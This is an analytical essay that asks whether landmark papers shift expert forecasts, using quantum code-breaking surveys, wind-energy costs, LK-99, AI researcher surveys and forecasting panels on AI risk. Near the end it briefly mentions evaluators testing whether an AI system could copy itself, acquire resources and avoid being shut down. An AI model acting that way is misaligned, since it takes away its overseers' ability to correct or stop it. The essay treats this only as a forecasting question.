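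Some of the increase would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind. "Within 10 years" meant by 2034 in the 2024 survey and by 2035 a year later, and the machine is more likely to exist by the later date. In 2024, the averages rose by 4 to 6 percentage points per year between the 10-year and 15-year questions. If the experts' beliefs had stayed the same, their averages would therefore have been roughly 23% and 40% in 2025.

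The loss of respondents could explain most of what remains. The table shows how losing the six experts would have affected the results if all of them had been sceptics whose answers for 2035 averaged 2% on the lower reading and 8% on the upper.

| | Lower reading | Upper reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 survey, within 10 years | 19% | 34% |
| The same answers, moved forward to 2035 | 23% | 40% |
| The same, without six sceptics | 27% | 47% |
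| 2025 survey, within 10 years | 28% | 49% |

This case is deliberately extreme, since it's unlikely that everyone who left was a sceptic. But it leaves out the effect of new people joining, which could have changed the averages further. The 2024 panel included experts working in China, and the 2025 panel had none.

The answer options cover wide ranges, which adds more noise. "About 50%" covers 30% to 70%. Mosca and Piani point out that someone who thinks the chance is about 30% could reasonably choose this answer one year and "unlikely" the next. In a panel of 26, that switch alone would move the upper average by 1.5 points.

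Comparing the same people over time avoids some of these problems. Fourteen experts answered every survey from 2019 to 2024. When Mosca and Piani lined up their answers by calendar year, the estimates were fairly consistent from one survey to the next, more so than the full panels' estimates. Mosca and Piani took this to mean that experts saw steady progress. So these experts' estimates didn't swing sharply from one publication to the next.

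The record set in 2025 also depends on the moving deadline. According to Ivezic, the surveys from 2019 to 2021 gave a higher chance of a code-breaking machine by the mid-2030s than the 2025 survey did. Mosca and Piani attribute a dip in 2022 and 2023 to lower expectations after the pandemic, when investors became more cautious and some research programmes paused. If so, part of the latest rise is a recovery from that dip.

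#### What moved the respondents

The experts mentioned Gidney's paper as one of several things that impressed them. Some also pointed to Google's Willow processor, which stored information in a group of qubits for more than twice as long as its best single qubit could. Others praised progress with machines built from neutral atoms, and a paper by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher that Gidney had built on. All of this happened between the same two surveys, so we can't tell from the survey averages how much each development affected the experts' estimates.

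The organisers usually attribute changes in the forecasts to developments across the field. Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2020* attributes the first shift in opinion since 2019 to general advances and changes in quantum computing. Their employer, evolutionQ, sells protection against quantum attacks, so it has a commercial interest in how urgent the threat appears. That doesn't make the experts' answers wrong, but it is a good reason to look at the individual answers as well as the headline result.

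Gidney's twenty-fold cut in the number of qubits needed is equivalent to a little over four doublings. If the number of qubits in the largest machines doubled every year, and size were the only obstacle, forecasters should have brought the date forward by about four years, or by almost nine if doubling took two years. Once we allow for the moving deadline, the rise in the survey averages is equivalent to bringing the date forward by about a year and a half, even if we assume that none of the rise came from the change of panel.

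That isn't necessarily an underreaction. Gidney's smaller machine would take up to a week to factor the number, while the 2019 design needed eight hours. The survey question is about a machine that can do it in less than 24 hours, so the new estimate doesn't directly answer it. The number of qubits is also only one obstacle, because they have to be accurate and connected to each other.

Some experts had expected improvements of this kind. In the 2024 survey, Elham Kashefi of the University of Edinburgh said that new factoring algorithms and better error correction could together shift the timeline suddenly. Experts who already expected the required number of qubits to fall had less reason to change their forecasts when it did.

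Experimental results may have a clearer effect on narrower questions. In 2024, Mosca and Piani also asked which types of hardware looked most promising, and machines built from cold atoms overtook those built from trapped ions. They attributed this to recent cold-atom experiments, and noted that some strong results for trapped ions came out after most respondents had answered. But they had shortened the question's deadline from 15 years to 10, which could have affected the ranking.

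#### The early tail

The chance of a code-breaking machine within five years is closer to a true tail estimate. In 2024, 18 of the 32 experts put it below 1%, but the upper average was 14%, half of which came from three people. Without the most confident of the three, the average would have been about 12%, close to the 11% reported the year before.

More papers appeared soon after the 2025 survey closed. One proposed the Pinnacle Architecture, which would need fewer than 100,000 physical qubits under aggressive assumptions. Ivezic argues that annual surveys can't keep up with such results and that organisations should track measurable progress instead. This would be faster, but an estimate of how large a machine must be doesn't show when someone will build it. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) reports that forecasts based on hardware still differ from expert surveys by about a decade. Its own forecast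 covers both, with most of the probability around the 2040s and a real chance of an earlier date.

The surveys therefore give some evidence that experts became more optimistic in 2025, but they don't show that Gidney's paper was the main reason. The median answer moved from the 5% to 30% range in 2024 to the border between that range and "about 50%" in 2025, so the change wasn't confined to the tail.

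### Wind-energy costs

Ryan Wiser and colleagues surveyed 163 wind energy experts in 2015 and published the results in 2016. The typical expert expected the cost of wind power to fall by 24–30% by 2030 and 35–41% by 2050, depending on whether the turbines were on land, fixed to the seabed or floating. The experts also saw a 10% chance that costs would fall by more than 40% by 2030.

Costs then fell much faster than the experts had predicted. Wiser and colleagues surveyed 140 experts in 2020 for a paper published in 2021. The typical expert expected costs to fall a further 37–49% by 2050, to about half the level predicted for that year in the first survey.

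Most of this change came from a new starting point. Suppose wind power cost 100 units at the time of the first survey, and experts predicted a 35% cut, to 65. If the cost had already fallen to 55 by the second survey, a predicted further cut of 37% would bring it to about 35. The predicted final cost would have nearly halved, but an analyst who compared only the two percentages would miss almost all of the revision.

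The two surveys were repeated cross-sections, so we can't calculate how much each expert revised their forecast. But the change is large, and the lower tail moved because the whole distribution shifted. No single publication is a plausible cause. Anyone who follows the industry would have seen the prices, and Wiser and colleagues attribute the lower forecasts to the previous five years of cost reductions and the further advances that experts expected.

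### LK-99

On 22 July 2023, researchers in South Korea claimed in two preprints that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but all confirmed ones need extreme cold or very high pressure. Forecasters on Manifold, Polymarket and Metaculus soon began estimating the probability that other laboratories would confirm the claim.

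Their forecasts rose sharply around the end of July. On 31 July, Sinéad Griffin of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory posted computer simulations of the electrons in LK-99, which showed a pattern often found in superconductors. Around the same time, a video from a Chinese university appeared to show a fragment of the material partly levitating over a magnet.

Neither the simulations nor the tilting fragment was strong evidence of superconductivity. The pattern in the simulations also occurs in materials that don't superconduct, and ordinary magnetism can make a fragment tilt upwards. If a forecaster gave the claim a 20% chance and thought this evidence was 1.5 times as likely if the claim was true as if it was false, she should have moved to about 27%. Moving to 50% would require evidence that was four times as likely if the claim was true.

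The forecasts fell in the first half of August, as more laboratories made the material and failed to find superconductivity. A team in Beijing traced a sudden drop in resistance to copper sulphide, an impurity in the samples. By the middle of the month, researchers at a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart had grown pure crystals and found that they were insulators. By then, the claim's probability on the markets was close to zero.

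LK-99 is the clearest example here of publications moving a forecast about an extreme outcome. The episode took less than four weeks, and little other news could have changed the odds. The simulations and the video appeared almost together, so their separate effects are harder to distinguish. The rise and fall in the odds also adds to the excess movement described earlier.

### Why the reactions differed

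A paper about a new mechanism, such as ice-cliff collapse, can raise the top of a forecast and barely change the middle. A refined estimate of a known quantity usually shifts the whole forecast. For example, a lower estimate of the qubits needed makes a code-breaking quantum computer somewhat more likely by any given date. Climate sensitivity is an exception. Because of the way feedbacks multiply warming, better evidence about them changes the upper estimate far more than the lower one.

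What a survey finds depends on how quickly others can check a claim. Annual surveys in June 2023 and June 2024 would have missed the LK-99 episode, while a single survey on 1 August 2023 would have been taken when experts' estimates were near their peak. The 2018 sea-level panel was like the August survey, because it met after the ice-cliff paper but before the lower figures that followed. Other researchers can check the calculations behind Gidney's estimate within months, but a full test requires building the machine.

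Who makes the forecasts also matters. Anyone could join the LK-99 markets, so some of the rise may have come from enthusiasts drawn by the publicity. However, the markets' daily prices show when opinion moved. The quantum survey can follow the same 14 specialists for years, but it can't date a change to within a few months. To find out how Gidney's paper affected their forecasts, the survey's organisers would have needed to question those specialists in April 2025 and again in June.

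## Have surveys of AI researchers moved after landmark results?

AI Impacts has conducted the longest-running survey of AI researchers four times since 2016, at irregular intervals. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of that year's questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022. In the table, "full automation of labour" means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

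| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | 3 May–28 June | 12 June–3 August | 5–24 October | December |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Years away at the time | 45 | 37 | 24 | 18 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Years away at the time | 120 | 142 | 93 | 74 |
| Median chance of extinction or a similar disaster | 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% |

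The last row combines answers to two questions. The 2016 and 2022 figures are for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. The 2024 figure is for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2023, the median answer to both questions was 5%.

The 2024 results come from Portfolio's press report, which also gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 wave. The difference probably comes from rounding, since 37 years from the summer of 2022 falls in 2059 or 2060.

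Researchers have become less likely to respond to AI Impacts' surveys. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 15% of those contacted in 2023 answered, a somewhat lower rate than in 2016. In December 2024, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%), some of which it had to discard because they came from people it had invited by mistake.

"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. OpenAI followed with GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. These are among the most influential results in AI, yet the year by which the average forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance moved by only one year. If those papers changed the average forecast, the effect had worn off by the summer of 2022 or something else had cancelled it out.

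### What changed by 2019

Zhang and colleagues ran their survey halfway through this period, in September and October 2019. They wrote to all 2,652 researchers with papers at the previous year's meetings of two leading conferences, and a fifth replied. A technical error had removed some questions from part of the survey, so they sent a corrected version in March 2020. They got usable forecasts from 296 new respondents, in addition to the 49 people they had matched to the 2016 survey.

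Neither group's HLMI forecast had changed significantly, though both were somewhat later than in 2016. The new respondents' views may have shifted later by more than the two-year difference suggests, because Zhang and colleagues gave them an easier definition. It required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, whereas the 2016 survey's definition covered every task. If researchers' views had not changed, they should have forecast an earlier date for the easier milestone.

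Forecasts of narrower achievements, by contrast, moved earlier. In 2016, respondents gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059. In 2019, they gave it an even chance of doing so by 2034. They had also become more optimistic about AI assembling any LEGO set and composing a Top 40 song.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 25-year shift for the bestseller may reflect progress in transformer-based language models, and cite the paper on Google's BERT. That is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after measuring the shift. A paper about language also gives researchers little reason to expect better LEGO assembly, so something broader than one line of research had probably raised their expectations.

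Researchers can consistently move their forecasts for some tasks earlier and leave their HLMI forecast unchanged, because HLMI requires machines to do every task and its date therefore depends on whichever task takes longest. A researcher who thinks no robot will be able to wire a house until 2060 can read an impressive paper on language models, move their forecast for writing a bestseller decades earlier, and still answer 2060 for HLMI. Landmark papers usually report progress on particular tasks, so a question about HLMI may be a poor way to measure their influence.

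In later waves of the AI Impacts survey, however, Grace and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 tasks covered in 2016 had later forecast dates and only three had earlier ones. Part of this shift arises because respondents say how many years remain, so they can't give a date in the past. If the 2016 forecast for a task was 2020, any answer in 2022 would count as a delay, even from someone who thought AI could already do it. AI Impacts kept all the old tasks in the survey whether or not it thought AI had achieved them.

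### The 13-year shift

The HLMI forecast finally moved between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues tested the difference among respondents who answered in the fixed-probabilities format and found that sampling error alone would produce a difference that large in about one in 10,000 surveys.

Over the same period, the forecast for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, compared with 13 years for HLMI. The time remaining fell by about 35% in both cases, from 142 years to 93 for full automation and from 37 to 24 for HLMI. Researchers seem to have shortened their nearer and more distant forecasts by a similar proportion.

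Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% year moved earlier by an average of one year, with 21 dates moving earlier and 11 later. This is less at odds with the HLMI result than it may seem, because the same percentage cut in the time remaining moves a nearer date by fewer years. The second survey took place 14 months after the first, so a task placed six years away in the first had to be less than five years away in the second for its date to move earlier at all. Cutting six years by 35% leaves just under four, which makes the date roughly a year earlier. For a task ten years away, the same cut would make the date a little over two years earlier.

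Respondents changed their minds about when HLMI would arrive, but not much about what would follow. AI Impacts asks whether AI that did nearly all research and development would set off an "intelligence explosion", in which technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer in both waves was about an even chance. The median estimates of how much technological progress would speed up after HLMI were also the same as in 2016.

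#### Could different respondents explain it?

The publication venues added in 2023 are unlikely to explain why the HLMI forecast shortened between 2022 and 2023, since researchers who published in them held similar views to the rest. A change in where respondents had studied is a more plausible cause, but it probably doesn't account for the whole change. In 2016, researchers educated in Asia put HLMI 30 years away, compared with 45 years for the whole sample, so a sample made up entirely of them would have shortened that year's forecast by only a third. The forecast shortened by slightly more than that between 2022 and 2023, and nothing suggests that the mix of respondents changed anywhere near as much.

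In 2023, people educated in Asia answered the survey at 84% of the overall rate. Women answered at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only around a tenth of the researchers invited.

The best check would be to compare the answers of people who took both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues compare whole samples and don't publish a count of repeat respondents. Even if everyone from 2022 had come back, repeat respondents would have made up only 27% of the 2023 sample.

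The number of useful comparisons would be far smaller. If 24% of respondents returned, as in the 2019 panel, about 177 people would have taken both surveys. AI Impacts gives many questions to a random subset of respondents, and only 62% answered the HLMI question in 2023. If the same share answered it in 2022, about 67 of the 177 would have answered it twice, and half of those would have answered it in the same format. That leaves about 34 people, fewer than Zhang and colleagues had.

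#### Which event caused it?

AI Impacts calls the interval "an eventful fourteen months". It included the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, along with OpenAI's technical report on its test results, as well as the launch of ChatGPT, the two open letters and the government activity mentioned earlier. Grace and colleagues don't attribute the shift to any one event.

The letters don't appear to have made the field as a whole more pessimistic. If they had convinced many researchers that advanced AI was dangerous, estimates of an extremely bad outcome should have risen, but the median didn't change and the mean fell. The letters might still have alarmed some respondents while others became calmer for different reasons.

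ChatGPT seems a more likely cause of the shorter timelines, because researchers could try it themselves. This evidence doesn't show that any paper from the period caused the shift. Even GPT-4's technical report was released alongside a product that many respondents would have used, which makes their effects hard to separate.

Over the next 14 months, the HLMI forecast moved another five years earlier, although nothing quite like the launch of ChatGPT happened in that period. The time remaining fell by a quarter for HLMI and by a fifth for full automation of labour. Two large revisions in the same direction could mean that researchers were still adjusting to what they had learned in 2023, or equally that AI had surprised them again. The lower response rate is another reason to be cautious about the smaller shift.

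AI Impacts' survey invitations may also delay the effect of news on forecasts. They link to past surveys, so respondents can look up the previous forecast before giving a new one. If respondents start from the old date and adjust it too little, the survey will understate the change in opinion.

### Did the tails move with the median?

Between 2022 and 2023, the year for a 10% chance of HLMI moved from 2029 to 2027. The year for a 50% chance moved by 13 years, but the 10% year could hardly have moved that far because it was only about seven years away in 2022. By 2023 it was about four years away, a reduction of roughly 40%. Rounding to whole years makes this imprecise, but the 10% year seems to have moved at least as much as the 50% year in proportion to its distance.

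The whole AI forecast shortened, as one would expect if researchers thought progress in general was faster than they had assumed. In the ice-cliff example, by contrast, a new mechanism raised the upper end of the forecast and barely affected the middle.

The year by which respondents give HLMI a 10% chance can also stay the same when their opinions change. Portfolio doesn't report that year for 2024, but suppose the wait until then had shrunk by about a quarter, as it did for the 50% year. Four years would become three, so counting from December 2024, the reported year would still be 2027, even though respondents had come to think an early arrival more likely. Comparing the probability of HLMI within a fixed number of years, such as five, would track near-term forecasts better.

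#### The probability of disaster

Researchers' estimates of the probability of an extremely bad outcome have not moved with their timelines. The median estimate was 5% in 2016 and 2% in 2019, even though timelines were much the same in both years. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) reports a median of 5% again for the 2022 survey. The median was still 5% in 2023, although expected timelines had shortened by more than a third.

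In 2024, the median probability that respondents gave for extinction or a similar loss of human power doubled from 5% to 10%. This may reflect only a small change of opinion, because respondents tend to give round numbers, and 5% and 10% are neighbouring answers. If the share of people who say 10% or more rises from 48% one year to 51% the next, the median can jump from 5% to 10%.

Respondents' estimates of the risk may have risen only slightly between 2023 and 2024, or considerably more. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In 2024, the share was 51% across the three versions of the question. The share who favoured "much slower" AI development rose from 5% to 9%, which is some other evidence of growing concern. A quarter of respondents in 2024 put the risk at 25% or higher, which is why the mean,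 18%, was so far above the median.

Perhaps few respondents based these estimates on research about AI risk. In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Only about 10% said it had been a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median risk estimate was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Someone who remembers only a few conversations about the subject has probably not read the papers on it, so a new paper is unlikely to change their answer unless they hear about it some other way.

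The survey may also prompt estimates from people who would not otherwise mention the risk. Portfolio describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concerns. The results don't conflict, because a person can give a catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation. So a paper could lead researchers to discuss extinction more without changing the probability they give it, or the reverse.

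### How three answers become a tail

AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers. In the fixed-years format, these are usually the probabilities of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 10, 20 and 50 years. The 2023 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within four years, but about half the respondents gave no probability for any date less than ten years away, so the fitted curves supplied their probabilities for the first decade.

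This can produce odd results. The two sets of answers below are invented, and each lies exactly on a gamma curve.

| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Fitted chance within 4 years | Fitted 50% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 19% | 41% | 4% | 66 years |
| After | 10% | 29% | 74% | 2% | 32 years |

If a researcher gave the first set of answers, read an impressive paper and then gave the second, her estimated chance of HLMI within 50 years would rise sharply and her estimate for ten years would stay at 10%. But her fitted chance within four years would halve, because the new curve has to start lower to pass through 10% at ten years and then rise so steeply. An analyst who looked only at the early tail would conclude that the paper had made her more sceptical.

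The 50% year can depend just as much on the curve. In the first set of answers, her probability is only 41% at 50 years, the latest date she was asked about, so the reported 66 years is an extrapolation.

AI Impacts then averages everyone's curves, so a small group can influence the early tail as much as the one persuaded expert did in the sea-level example. If one researcher in five gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2027 and the others give it 0%, the averaged curve reaches 10% in 2027.

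Zhang and colleagues took the median of the curves' parameters, and also tried averaging the curves as a check. Both methods gave nearly the same 50% year for their 2019 data, but the median method gave a steeper curve, with less probability at very early and very late dates. If a survey team switched from averaging to the median between waves, both tails could shrink without any change in opinion.

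The 2016 result also depends on how the answers are combined. Averaging the curves puts the year of 50% probability at 2061, while using median parameters puts it at 2058. This three-year gap between two summaries of the same answers is larger than the one-year change that AI Impacts reported between 2016 and 2022.

AI Impacts (2024) published a report by Tom Adamczewski on this problem, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* In December 2024, AI Impacts also released open-source code for reanalysing the 2023 survey. Other researchers can use it to check whether a change in the tail remains under a different curve or average. The most useful way to measure a paper's effect would be to compare how many people in each wave gave at least a 10% chance within ten years. Half of them answered that question directly, so the comparison wouldn't need fitted curves.

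### Two nearly identical questions, decades apart

The forecasts depend more on whether respondents are asked about tasks or occupations than on anything that happened between survey waves. In 2023, respondents gave machines a 10% chance of doing every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For occupations, the years were 2037 and 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

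Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ so much. One possible reason is that the question on occupations comes after several others. Respondents first estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated and estimate when that will happen, so they already have a hard-to-automate job in mind when they reach the question on full automation of labour. Respondents to the HLMI question get no such preparation, and they are told to assume that science continues without major disruption.

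The survey questions about HLMI and full automation of labour can show opposite changes, which makes it hard to trace the influence of papers. Between 2016 and 2022, the year by which researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI moved one year earlier, while the equivalent year for full automation of labour moved 28 years later. Someone who relied on the second question would conclude that researchers had become much more sceptical during the years of the transformer, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Forecasts for individual occupations were also mixed. AI researchers expected their own job to become automatable sooner than they had in 2016, but they gave later dates for surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople.

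Answers to the two questions have moved in the same direction since 2022, which makes the recent shortening of timelines more convincing than either set of answers would alone. In 2024, the two estimates were still 56 years apart.

The answer format also affects the estimates. In the 2019 survey, the fixed-probabilities format produced timelines 57% shorter than the fixed-years format. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts used a third method. It asked respondents how far their own area had come towards human-level performance during their time in it, and extended that rate into the future instead of asking for a date. The median projection was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for full automation.

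In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers' forecast was 69 years earlier when the question asked about every task instead of every occupation. Switching from the occupation wording to the task wording between surveys would therefore have moved the forecast about five times as much as the task forecast moved from 2022 to 2023.

### The latest answers are older than they look

Researchers answered the 2024 survey wave in December 2024, although the results were not published until September 2026. METR's March 2025 paper on AI time horizons and *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, therefore could not have influenced their answers. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a widely discussed scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and reach superhuman ability within a few years.

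Publication delays can make a change in forecasts look like a response to a paper that came out after the survey was conducted. The journal version of the 2023 survey came out in October 2025, two years after the fieldwork and seven months after METR's time-horizon paper. On a chart arranged by publication date, the 50% year for HLMI would fall from 2047 to 2042 soon after that paper and *AI 2027*, although researchers had revised their forecasts before either existed.

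## How much do AI forecasters change when the same people are asked again?

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, but the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people about once a month. The institute started the panel in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the US public and 60 superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Most of them qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency.

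Each survey has five or six forecasting questions, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on it. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. Panelists write a rationale for each forecast, and experts' rationales average 92 words. Panelists wrote 1.7 million words of rationales in the first three waves, over 600,000 of them from experts and superforecasters.

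The experts who agreed to take part differed somewhat from those invited. In the first wave, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of those invited. 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the main results barely changed. But the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and reweighting can't show how the estimates of those who left would have changed.

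### One question, nine months apart

The first question the institute repeated was about AI's impact on society by the end of 2040. Panelists divided 100% probability among the levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is an event comparable to the rise of humans.

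The institute first asked this in summer 2025 and asked again in April and May 2026. The table gives each group's mean expected level. The first two rows cover the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times.

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives no margin of error for these changes, but the spread of individual changes allows a rough estimate. Of the 264 people, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. If individual changes follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.9 levels. At least 204 of the 264 must have been experts, so the standard error of the experts' mean change is about 0.06. The experts' mean rise of 0.20 levels is about three times that,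 so it is unlikely to be noise.

Most of the rise seems to have come from small changes. About 40 people made a large move up and 29 made a large move down, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a fifth of the time. Even if the large moves averaged 1.5 levels, the 11 extra people moving up would have raised the group's mean by only 0.06. If a paper had converted a few panelists and left the others unchanged, the rise would have come mostly from large changes.

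The share of experts who considered level 8 the likeliest outcome also rose, from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from level 7 in 2025 to level 8 in 2026.

#### Did the tail move too?

In the first wave, experts gave AI a 32% chance of reaching level 9 or 10. In the eighth, they gave it 35%, with 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. Their probability for level 8 or above rose from 63% to 70%, with about four percentage points of the increase going to level 8 and three to the top two levels.

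These figures are averages over all the experts who answered each wave, so a change of 3 points could partly reflect who took part. The comparison also combines levels 9 and 10, so it can't show whether the probability of the most extreme outcome rose. But the whole distribution shifted, as in the AI Impacts surveys, and there is no sign that the tail moved on its own.

The fixed deadline makes the shift look slightly smaller than it was, because AI had nine fewer months left to reach each level at the time of the second survey.

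#### What might have caused the shift

The public's forecasts hardly moved. They might have risen about as much as the experts' forecasts if experts had simply reacted to products that everybody could try. This rough comparison is consistent with experts responding to more technical information, such as papers and benchmark results, but also with most people not following AI news closely.

Panelists may also have influenced each other. After the institute published the first results in November 2025, panelists could compare their forecasts with everyone else's. The gap between experts and superforecasters then narrowed from 0.36 levels to 0.17. Some superforecasters may have deferred to the experts, or both groups may have seen the same evidence and the superforecasters had further to move. The institute had not yet repeated any other question, so there is no unrelated question to use as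 a comparison.

The rationales are the best place to look for the influence of particular studies, but Murphy and colleagues' summary of the first-wave rationales for this question doesn't mention any. Panelists who expected a large impact argued that AI adds to intelligence itself, or that people were adopting it faster than earlier technologies. Those who expected less pointed to shortages of energy and chips, or to how long earlier inventions took to spread. One wrote that the integrated circuit took about 15 years to change electronics. A single paper seems unlikely to settle any of these disagreements.

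Panelists cited specific results more often on narrower questions. When asked how fast AI would progress by 2030, several mentioned METR's time-horizon trend. On a question about AI helping to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, one forecaster reported becoming much more optimistic after an OpenAI researcher's announcement about GPT-5 a few weeks earlier. However, the announcement was not a study, and the panel had not asked the question before, so the forecaster's answer can't be compared with an earlier one.

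Panelists can also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers the ninth wave, some panelists took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that governments would soon restrict AI releases. Others thought voluntary restraint by companies would make government action less necessary.

### A record set while the survey was open

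To calculate a time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has an AI system attempt the same tasks. Systems usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to this relationship and finds the task length at which the system's predicted success rate is 50% or 80%. An 80% time horizon of three hours means that the system should complete four out of five tasks that take a skilled person three hours, though the system itself may finish them in minutes.

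In the eighth wave, panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any system would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR's result for the Mythos preview raised the record to 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was most of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

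The institute's report on the wave doesn't compare answers from before and after 8 May. Such a comparison could show who had heard the news. The question was about the longest time horizon achieved by the end of the year, so nobody who knew of the new 3.1-hour record had a reason to give a lower answer. If many experts did so on 9 and 10 May, they hadn't heard about the result, and there would be little point in looking for its effect on their other forecasts.

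The comparison could then show whether the record changed forecasts for 2040 only if the effect was very large. If 40 of the 264 repeat panelists answered after the record, and individual changes varied as much as before, early and late answers would have to differ by about 0.4 levels for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is twice the experts' rise over nine months. A single benchmark score probably shouldn't move a forecast about 2040 that far.

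The panel's answers also suggest that many experts expected rapid progress to slow down soon. An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the record would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Yet the median expert gave 2030 as the year by which an eight-hour horizon had a 50% chance of being reached, and the median superforecaster gave 2028. Medians from two questions can come from different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone's forecasts were inconsistent. Someone who expects a slowdown can raise her forecast for December after a new record without changing her forecast for 2030.

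More frequent forecasts would make it easier to tell when a forecast changed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard where several AI models forecast catastrophic risks in close to real time. If those forecasts jump after a paper appears, that will show how language models respond to the paper, but experts may respond differently.

### Weeks of reading and argument

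People answering a monthly survey have little reason to engage with evidence that contradicts their views. The Forecasting Research Institute has also run two exercises in which participants spent weeks engaging with such evidence.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks. They first forecast alone, then discussed their estimates in teams, and could earn money for persuading others. Few people changed their minds. At the end, the median superforecaster gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a 0.38% chance, while the median AI expert gave it 3%.

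One possible explanation was that participants hadn't engaged deeply enough with the other side's case. In 2023, the institute therefore brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts in the field, and most of the 11 "sceptics" were superforecasters. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for questions that could resolve their disagreement. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

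Neither group moved substantially towards the other. By the end, the median concerned participant gave an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 0.12%. By Bayes' rule, a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach the concerned group's estimate. The invented ice-cliff paper had a ratio of 5.4, and even three independent papers of that strength would not be enough.

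Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that a lack of effort or understanding didn't explain the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group. The two groups also had fairly similar expectations for the next few years. They disagreed about what would happen later, and about broader questions such as how quickly the world tends to change and how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs. Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave AI a 30% chance of causing severe harm to humanity, such as a major fall in population, and the concerned group gave it 40%.

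The participants also forecast how they would react to future evidence. One of the most useful questions was whether independent evaluators would report by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-point gap between the groups by only about 1 percentage point. There were only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so the result can't represent the whole field. But if they expected even that answer to bring them so little closer, an ordinary paper is unlikely to do more.

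A later pilot study suggests that evidence changes forecasts more when it is about something people don't already expect. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would triple the pace of AI progress, measured by growth in effective compute (computing power combined with more efficient algorithms). When they assumed that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, both groups gave higher estimates, and their medians became somewhat closer, at 20.5% and 18%.

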